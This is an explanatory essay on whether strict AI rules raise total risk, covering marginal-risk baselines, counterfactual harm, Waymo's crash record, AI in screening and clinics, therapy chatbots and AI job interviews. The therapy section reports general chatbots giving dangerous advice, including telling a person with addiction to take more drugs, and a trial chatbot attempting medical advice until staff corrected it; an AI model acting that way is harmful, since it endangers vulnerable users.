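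The answer also depends on which existing tools are included in the comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the newer baseline, each model can look safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. For example, if a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk, fifteen models in a row could all pass and together double the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies use several different baselines, which makes such a rise harder to notice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes standards fixed at one point in time from assessments of marginal risk.

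Some AI companies compare their risks with those of their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

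Williams and her co-authors doubt that companies can know this. A company may misjudge a rival's safeguards because it can't see them all. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, or may do more damage by using both models together. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot that gives the same advice reaches more people.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares this reasoning to a laboratory excusing its 1 percent monthly chance of starting a pandemic because another laboratory is equally careless. But the excuse also fails under a correct calculation of marginal risk, because it treats the other laboratory's risk as a replacement for the first's. If the two risks are independent, having both laboratories instead of one raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1 percent to almost 2 percent.

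The comparison is harder when no single contribution makes a difference alone. Williams and her co-authors imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable. A regulator that judged each mine only by its marginal risk would find nothing to correct, so it also has to consider the combined effect of all the mines.

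### Victims with names and victims without

The eye program prevents a net 70 missed cases per 1,000 compared with the service people actually get. Suppose it finds the disease in 110 patients whom that service would have missed, but misses it in 40 whom the service would have diagnosed. Those 40 can learn what happened, because a doctor can look at the old photograph and point to the disease. These *identified victims* can sue, and a newspaper can print their names.

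If the regulator keeps the program off the market, 150 patients go undiagnosed. The program would have helped 110 of them, but no patient knows whether they are among the 110. Those 110 are *statistical victims*, which means we can estimate how many there are without knowing who they are. Officials therefore face the imbalance that the FDA's commissioner complained of. The other 40 patients can blame them for approving the program, while the 110 don't know that refusing it harmed them.

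AI could make some statistical victims identifiable. If a hospital keeps its photographs, it can later run the program on them and list the patients whose disease the program would have found. It can't do this for people nobody examined, who may have lost the most.

Blindness is equally serious whether or not the victim can be identified, so a count of total harm should include identified and unidentified victims equally. But identification can matter for other reasons. The German commission would forbid programming a car to trade one person's life against another's in an unavoidable accident, but it would accept general programming that reduces the number of injuries, which lowers people's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt.

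### The same average with different victims

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show why an average can hide who is harmed. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the rest.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
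| Survive because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have the same survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and his co-authors write that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

They define *counterfactual harm* as how much worse off someone is than he or she would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

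expected harm = average of max(0, *U*₀ − *U*₁)

*U*₁ is how well off a patient is after the treatment, and *U*₀ is how well off the same patient would have been under the default. Taking the maximum with zero prevents one patient's gain from canceling another's harm. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit is calculated the same way with *U*₁ and *U*₀ swapped, and is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, the amount by which each treatment raises the chance of survival.

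A clinical trial can't measure this harm directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The survival rates alone are consistent with either treatment having killed between 0 and 20 of every 100 patients who would otherwise have lived. To narrow that range, researchers need to understand how the treatment works.

The researchers also studied a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. Compared with the dose that helped patients most on average, a lower dose could cut the expected harm to individuals by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the benefit.

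The choice of default affects who seems to cause the harm. If the default is a world without the eye program, the program harms 40 patients and a regulator that blocks it harms nobody. If the default is a world where the program is already in use, a regulator that withdraws it harms 110 patients and helps 40. The net difference is 70 missed cases either way. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that also uses a default level of well-being. Richens and his co-authors object that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple cases.

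### When might a higher total be acceptable?

Richens and his co-authors let a decision-maker give extra weight to harm. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 85 percent of patients and kills 15 percent. Among 200 patients, it saves 85 who would have died and kills 15 who would have lived, for a net gain of 70 lives. Treatment 1 saves 60 and kills nobody. A doctor who counts each death caused by treatment twice scores treatment 2 at 55 and so chooses treatment 1, even though ten more patients die in total.

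Many people would think it reasonable to give a harmed patient more weight than a helped one, but some decisions are justified only if that weight is very large. To reject the eye program, which helps 110 patients and harms 40, a regulator would have to count each harmed patient as at least 2.75 helped ones. If regulators stated the weight they used, other people could judge whether it was reasonable.

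Consent can justify a higher total risk when people are choosing risks for themselves. The German commission thought it might be ethically necessary to introduce automated driving if it reduced harm, but it had doubts about forcing everyone to use it, so it was willing to let people keep driving even if machines were safer. Consent is a poor reason to ban the eye program, however, because a clinic can ask patients whether they want to use it, and a ban takes that choice away.

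Unlike the car's occupants, people outside it are not asked to accept the risk from either a human driver or a machine. Suppose human drivers kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, while self-driving cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but ten more pedestrians would die. Under Britain's draft principles, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A regulator might reasonably refuse these cars until their makers protect pedestrians better, though each year of delay would mean 20 more deaths overall. The case for refusal is weaker if most pedestrians also travel by car and so share the benefit.

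Accountability is a weaker reason to accept more harm, because governments can often provide it without keeping the safer technology out of use. A patient may know which doctor missed a disease but not whether to blame a program's maker or the hospital that used it. The German commission expected responsibility for driving to shift from motorists to manufacturers, operators and public authorities, and wanted liability law to reflect this. If the law makes someone liable for the program's mistakes, the 40 patients it harms can seek compensation while the program still saves the sight of the other 110.

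## Would holding back driverless cars cost lives?

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and public records cover their crashes and those of human drivers in the same places. Few other uses of AI have such good evidence on whether a strict rule would raise total risk. An influential 2017 forecast on the question predates most of those records.

### RAND's forecast

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model they built at RAND, an American research institute. It estimates yearly road deaths in a future with driverless cars and in one without. The estimates rest on the user's assumptions, rather than the model's predictions, about how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, and when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at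 first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how they change the amount people travel.

*The Enemy of Good*, a companion report, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of that report's 500 scenarios.

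| | Allow early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with people | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars do 80 percent of US driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, driverless cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the strict rule allows any on the road. Waiting therefore leads to more deaths, because the cars take longer to improve and people start switching to them later.

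Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. At best, waiting led to about the same number of deaths, and only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project, but said neither he nor the companies had influenced the research.

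The early scenario was too optimistic about timing, since nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. That year Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a public taxi service in Phoenix, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes crash rates for its cars and for human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

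| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

The driverless cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected at the human rate, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

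The human rates come from police reports and official mileage in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because a federal study estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or crashes in which airbags deploy, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

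Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported crashes. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

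### What outside researchers found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study of Waymo's crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors that ordinary cars don't have. Their sample covered 736 crashes from all companies, and they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 percent of them.

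Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common, and the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often. The study found no clear advantage for cyclists, but it included only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists.

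Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.28. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to dense city streets, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90 percent lower than human drivers' by its own figures and 76 percent lower by those of Teoh and colleagues, though the latter include only five Waymo crashes.

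The outside study still depends on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless car companies with the mix among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

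A car that brakes abruptly could produce the same ratio by causing others to hit it. Teoh and colleagues found evidence against this explanation for Waymo, because other vehicles ran into its cars no more often than they ran into human-driven ones.

Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found that 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars injured someone, compared with 28 percent of driverless ones. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in injury rates. But they can't explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened.

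Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a bar for driverless cars. GHSA, an association of state safety officials, complains instead in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by human drivers. If most passengers would otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver, comparing driverless cars with the average driver overstates their benefit. Waymo reports that no public data would allow a full comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

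### Too few miles to count deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work, gives the smallest useful figure for deaths. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death:

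e^(−1.09 × 2.75) ≈ 0.05

Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. If there were one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate were close to the human one.

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers, at the rate in their data, would have had only about one. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six, so the difference would be statistically clear only if Waymo had had at most one.

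Such small numbers also depend on which crashes are included. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault could include his death.

The claim that Waymo saves lives is therefore based on its much lower rate of serious injuries. This is good indirect evidence, since deaths and serious injuries both usually come from violent crashes, but it applies to city streets and not yet to freeways.

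### Do cars have to be in wide use to improve?

Kalra and Groves assumed that driverless cars would improve mainly by driving more. Waymo's record only partly supports this. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year, yet they already have over 75 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible, but it has largely happened, at least on the streets where Waymo operates.

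Waymo's safety advantage also shows little sign of having grown with experience. A study by Waymo researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, about the same as the latest figure. But Waymo moved into new cities and harder streets in the meantime, so it may have used what it learned to expand without becoming less safe.

Waymo still needed public roads to get this far. The record supports letting companies run small fleets early, but gives less reason to think they must sell millions of imperfect cars to learn. RAND's other reason against waiting, that every year of delay leaves more of the driving to people, matters more now that Waymo's cars are this much safer.

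### Can one bad crash stop everything?

Kalra warned that a backlash against a single crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause more deaths than any other outcome. Two crashes helped to end individual programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the Cruise car dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October.

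One company's serious failure did not stop Waymo, the safest company, however, and its driverless miles rose from 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. The failure might have stopped Waymo if Waymo had been responsible for it, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Driverless cars also fail in ways that people rarely do. After hitting someone, a driverless car may move again without checking where the person is, whereas a human driver will usually stop and look first. In April and May 2023, Cruise cars sideswiped each other in two minor incidents. A light knock can also leave a driverless car stranded. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Driverless cars are towed more often because companies retrieve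 any car that can't resume driving itself. A stranded car may hold up traffic or an ambulance without appearing in crash statistics.

The results for Waymo can't be extended to its competitors. Cruise's crashes were more likely than Waymo's to be serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise published too little mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate per mile. A rule that kept out a much less safe company could reduce total risk, even though a ban on Waymo would increase it.

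### What do the rides replace?

A driverless ride prevents crashes only if it replaces a more dangerous journey. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home adds a car to the road. Empty cars also add to traffic. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

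Waymo's effect on injury crashes depends on how much human driving its service replaces. At the company's own injury rates, 100 Waymo miles cause about as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. If every 100 Waymo miles replaced fewer than 18 miles of human driving, injury crashes would increase, even if total driving rose only slightly. This contradicts Waymo's argument that its service could increase crashes only by increasing total driving by over 80 percent, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo's published data do not show how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

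### Which rules keep the cars off the road?

The main American federal rule aimed at driverless cars only requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required these reports since 2021, partly so that it can find defects and order recalls. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold for minor damage closer to the one for police reports. California has required crash reports from companies testing driverless cars since 2014.

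These duties probably displace very few rides, and they made the outside studies possible. But no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separately for cars with and without a human driver. This would let regulators compare every company's crash rate with that of human drivers, at little cost to the companies.

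Other rules can delay the cars themselves. California requires companies to get permits before carrying passengers without a driver. Regulators wrote federal vehicle standards for cars that people drive, so a design without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, by Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, examines how such exemptions could work.

Britain is stricter because its 2024 Act requires self-driving cars to wait for safety principles that are not due in Parliament until 2027. The United Nations rule adopted in June 2026 may speed up approval elsewhere by giving countries a common test.

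It is hard to tell how many driverless miles any of these rules has prevented. Waymo needed no general federal approval for its software but drove only 40 million miles in 2024, so cost and technical difficulty must have slowed it as well.

### A worked estimate for Phoenix

Suppose a rule had kept Waymo out of Phoenix for a year. Phoenix is a good test case because two estimates of its human drivers' crash rate are nearly the same once both are corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' figure is 2.0 (1.36 before the correction).

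Subtracting the mileage in the IIHS study from Waymo's latest total gives about 64 million miles in the eighteen months to June 2026, or 43 million a year. The rule would displace all of them, so *d* is 43. As with Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the formula reduces to:

extra crashes = *d*(*b* − *a*)

Waymo's own rate in Phoenix, *a*, is 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. The harm from the alternative, *b*, is 1.95 multiplied by the number of human-driven miles that each Waymo mile replaces. That number is an assumption:

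- **Low:** half of Waymo's miles are empty, as in California, and only half of the passengers would otherwise have gone by car. Each Waymo mile replaces a quarter of a mile of human driving.
- **Middle:** half the miles are empty, but every passenger would otherwise have driven. Each mile replaces half a mile.
- **High:** every passenger would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi that travels just as far empty. Each mile replaces a full mile.

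| Effect of keeping Waymo out for a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, injury crashes per million Waymo miles | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Extra injury crashes | −3 | 18 | 60 |
| Extra crashes with serious injury or death | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The last row uses Waymo's rates for serious crashes in Phoenix, 0.01 for its cars and 0.10 for human drivers. In the low case, the rule slightly reduces injury crashes but increases serious ones, because Waymo's advantage is greater for those. The low case also treats walking and public transport as harmless, so it understates the harm of keeping Waymo out. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be in about one fatal crash over 43 million miles, so even the high case implies at most about one extra fatal crash a year.

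A milder rule could let the cars operate but require improvements. A rule that made them a tenth safer would still increase injury crashes if it cut the miles they drove by more than 12 percent in the middle case, or 4 percent in the high case.

These numbers are small because Waymo's mileage equals only about 0.2 percent of the distance people drove on Phoenix's ordinary roads in 2024. Replacing a tenth of that driving with driverless taxis, mile for mile, would prevent about 2,800 injury crashes a year if the taxis' crash rate stayed the same over nearly fifty times as many miles.

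## Do limits on AI in health care and hiring keep worse practices in place?

The evidence on AI in health care and hiring is more scattered than the crash records for driverless cars. Trials can show whether people do better with AI than with the alternative, but not how many people use the alternative instead of AI because of a rule. The displacement argument depends on both, and researchers know much more about the first.

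### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which AI decided whether each X-ray needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

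The final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference may be due to chance, because the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate by as much as 20 percent, and they succeeded.

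Other results favour AI more clearly. Breast cancer screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill.

If a rule removed the AI, two radiologists would again read each Swedish woman's X-rays, so the trial's comparison group is the right baseline. On the central estimate, about one more woman in 5,000 would have an interval cancer, though the true effect might be zero. Radiologists would also have almost 80 percent more reading to do. Where radiologists are scarce, that could lead to longer waits or less screening. Those effects may matter more than the difference in accuracy, but the trial did not measure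 them. At least one radiologist read every X-ray in the trial, so the results don't show that AI could read them alone.

### Better notes in Kenya, but not clearly better health

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The chain uses a program called AI Consult, which reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. It runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

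Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system. Among about 9,300 patients, experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those in the AI group and 2.0 percent of those in the group without it.

Those raw rates are misleading because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the program. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer failures to one more. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

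The program did improve the visit notes. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI. Several of its authors worked for the company.

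Reducing errors may have changed patients' health little because about 98 percent of them had no treatment failure with or without the program. A trial of sicker patients might find a larger effect. The program cost only four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it. But a rule that kept it out of these clinics would have done little measurable harm in the first two weeks.

The model was GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Much more capable models were available by the time the results came out in 2026. Any trial that measures patients' health will have this problem, whereas researchers can test a new model on written cases within days. Agweyu and colleagues note that language models match or beat clinicians on some of these cases. But written cases leave out much of a clinician's work, because someone has already examined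 the patient and decided what to write down.

### Would AI do better without the doctor?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that in tasks that depend on thinking, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. They list five such tasks: taking a patient's history, identifying possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatment and managing chronic disease. They claim that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, a person who corrects it tends to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI that is better than doctors to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

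Khosla is a venture capitalist, and co-author Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Doctors also have an interest in the question. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that "physicians have to be in the loop."

The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Many studies in which AI beats doctors measure whether recommended steps were followed, often with simulated patients. Hospitals have measured this for decades and have learned that better scores do not always mean healthier patients. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

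That trial is weaker evidence against Emanuel and his co-authors than it looks, because it tested AI with a clinician rather than AI alone. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed only 20 percent and ignored 23 percent, and the experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72 percent of cases. The officers may therefore have wasted much of the benefit. But the experts rated 4 percent of the warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and without a clinician nobody could have rejected them.

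Current rules and payment systems in medicine restrict AI mostly by assuming that a person supervises it. epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability law also assume one. To learn whether this raises total risk, researchers would have to compare the health of patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by a clinician using AI. Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial made this comparison. For patients who can't see a clinician, the relevant comparison is between AI alone and no care.

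### Therapy chatbots in trials

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, which is stricter than requiring supervision. Most trials of therapy chatbots compare them with little or no treatment.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it and the others went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some of them would have improved without the chatbot, but users also did better than people on the waiting list.

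Therabot's good results apply to a chatbot with people watching it. Staff stepped in 15 times because of suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice, according to a software vendor's blog post, *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Compared with a book, ordinary care or a place on a waiting list, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and had no clear effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten trials used older chatbots that choose from prepared replies, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

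A trial of 995 distressed students did compare AI with human therapists, who led group therapy. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that after twelve weeks, anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower with AI than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better than waiting at reducing anxiety, so it was easy to beat. The result doesn't show that a chatbot can match a good therapist working with one patient.

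### Harm from general chatbots

The most alarming reports concern chatbots that nobody tested for treating patients. Illinois legislator Bob Morgan began work on the state's ban after social workers told him chatbots had given dangerous advice to people with addiction, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. One chatbot told someone with an addiction to take more drugs, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). TechTarget describes a Stanford study in which therapy chatbots built on language models showed stigma towards some conditions and enabled dangerous behaviour.

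These reports show that chatbots can do serious harm, but not how often. A therapist hears about the client whom a chatbot encouraged to take drugs, but rarely about someone who felt better after using one and never came in.

Trials have the opposite weakness, because they measure average benefit well but usually miss rare harm. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, to ChatGPT or to nothing for three weeks, and recorded no safety incidents. But the ChatGPT group had only 60 people. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one user in 100, there would be a 55 percent chance that it harmed none of them, but it would harm about 10,000 in a million users. The researchers also excluded people in psychiatric treatment, who may be at greater risk.

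### What would people use instead of a banned chatbot?

For many people, the alternative to a therapy chatbot is no treatment. Fewer than a third of Americans live in places with enough mental health professionals, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 58 percent of people with symptoms serious enough for professional help don't seek it. In rich countries, only 23 percent of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment.

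Others could see a therapist, and a ban might help them if the chatbot had been keeping them from better care. A third group would turn to a general chatbot, which is free and immediately available and may fall outside the ban. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the Therabot researchers' warning that companion chatbots can be highly engaging even though they have not been trained to treat clinical symptoms or evaluated for that use.

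The trial by Kuta and colleagues shows that the therapy app's benefit depends heavily on what people would otherwise use. On one standard questionnaire, the app reduced depression by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no treatment, and ChatGPT reduced it by 0.44.

| What app users do after a ban | Average loss of benefit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All go without treatment | 0.47 |
| Half go without and half use ChatGPT | 0.25 |
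| All use ChatGPT | 0.03 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are rough, and neither chatbot showed a clear benefit on a second depression questionnaire. The estimates also describe the average user, who was not in crisis. The therapy app referred people who mentioned suicide to national helplines, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards for the ChatGPT group. If those safeguards were worse, a ban that moved people from the app to ChatGPT could seriously harm a few of them while barely changing the average.

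No widely reported study has measured what people in Illinois did after the state's ban on AI therapy took effect in August 2025. The title of Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* is a plausible prediction rather than a measurement. Even if chatbot use in the state kept growing, researchers would need to know whether it grew more slowly than elsewhere and whether people had moved from specialised apps to general chatbots.

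The ban may also displace few people because companies can avoid it. In the University of Illinois' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, who supports the law, doubts that a maximum fine of $10,000 will deter companies. Will Rinehart of AEI, quoted in the Daily Herald, asks whether a company could comply by putting a disclaimer on its website. If so, people would keep using the same chatbot under a different description, and the ban would not protect them.

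### Job interviews by AI

The largest experiment on AI in hiring took place in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

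The AI's interviews led to job offers for 9.73 percent of applicants, compared with 8.70 percent for interviews by people, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were 17 percent more likely to get a job and stay at least a month. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The researchers think the AI gathered more useful information because it was more consistent than a large team of recruiters.

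The AI had drawbacks too. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 percent of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the findings come from one company, one labour market and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company.

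Other applicants may be less willing to be interviewed by AI. In *Better Together* (2025), which also reports experiments with real vacancies, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it. Some of the others might have skipped any extra step that long, but an employer that relies on such interviews could still lose good candidates.

### Is the software fairer than the recruiter?

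In Jabarian and Henkel's survey of applicants, 5.98 percent of those interviewed by a person reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30 percent of those interviewed by AI. These figures measure applicants' perceptions, not whether recruiters treated equally qualified men and women differently. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would choose fairly.

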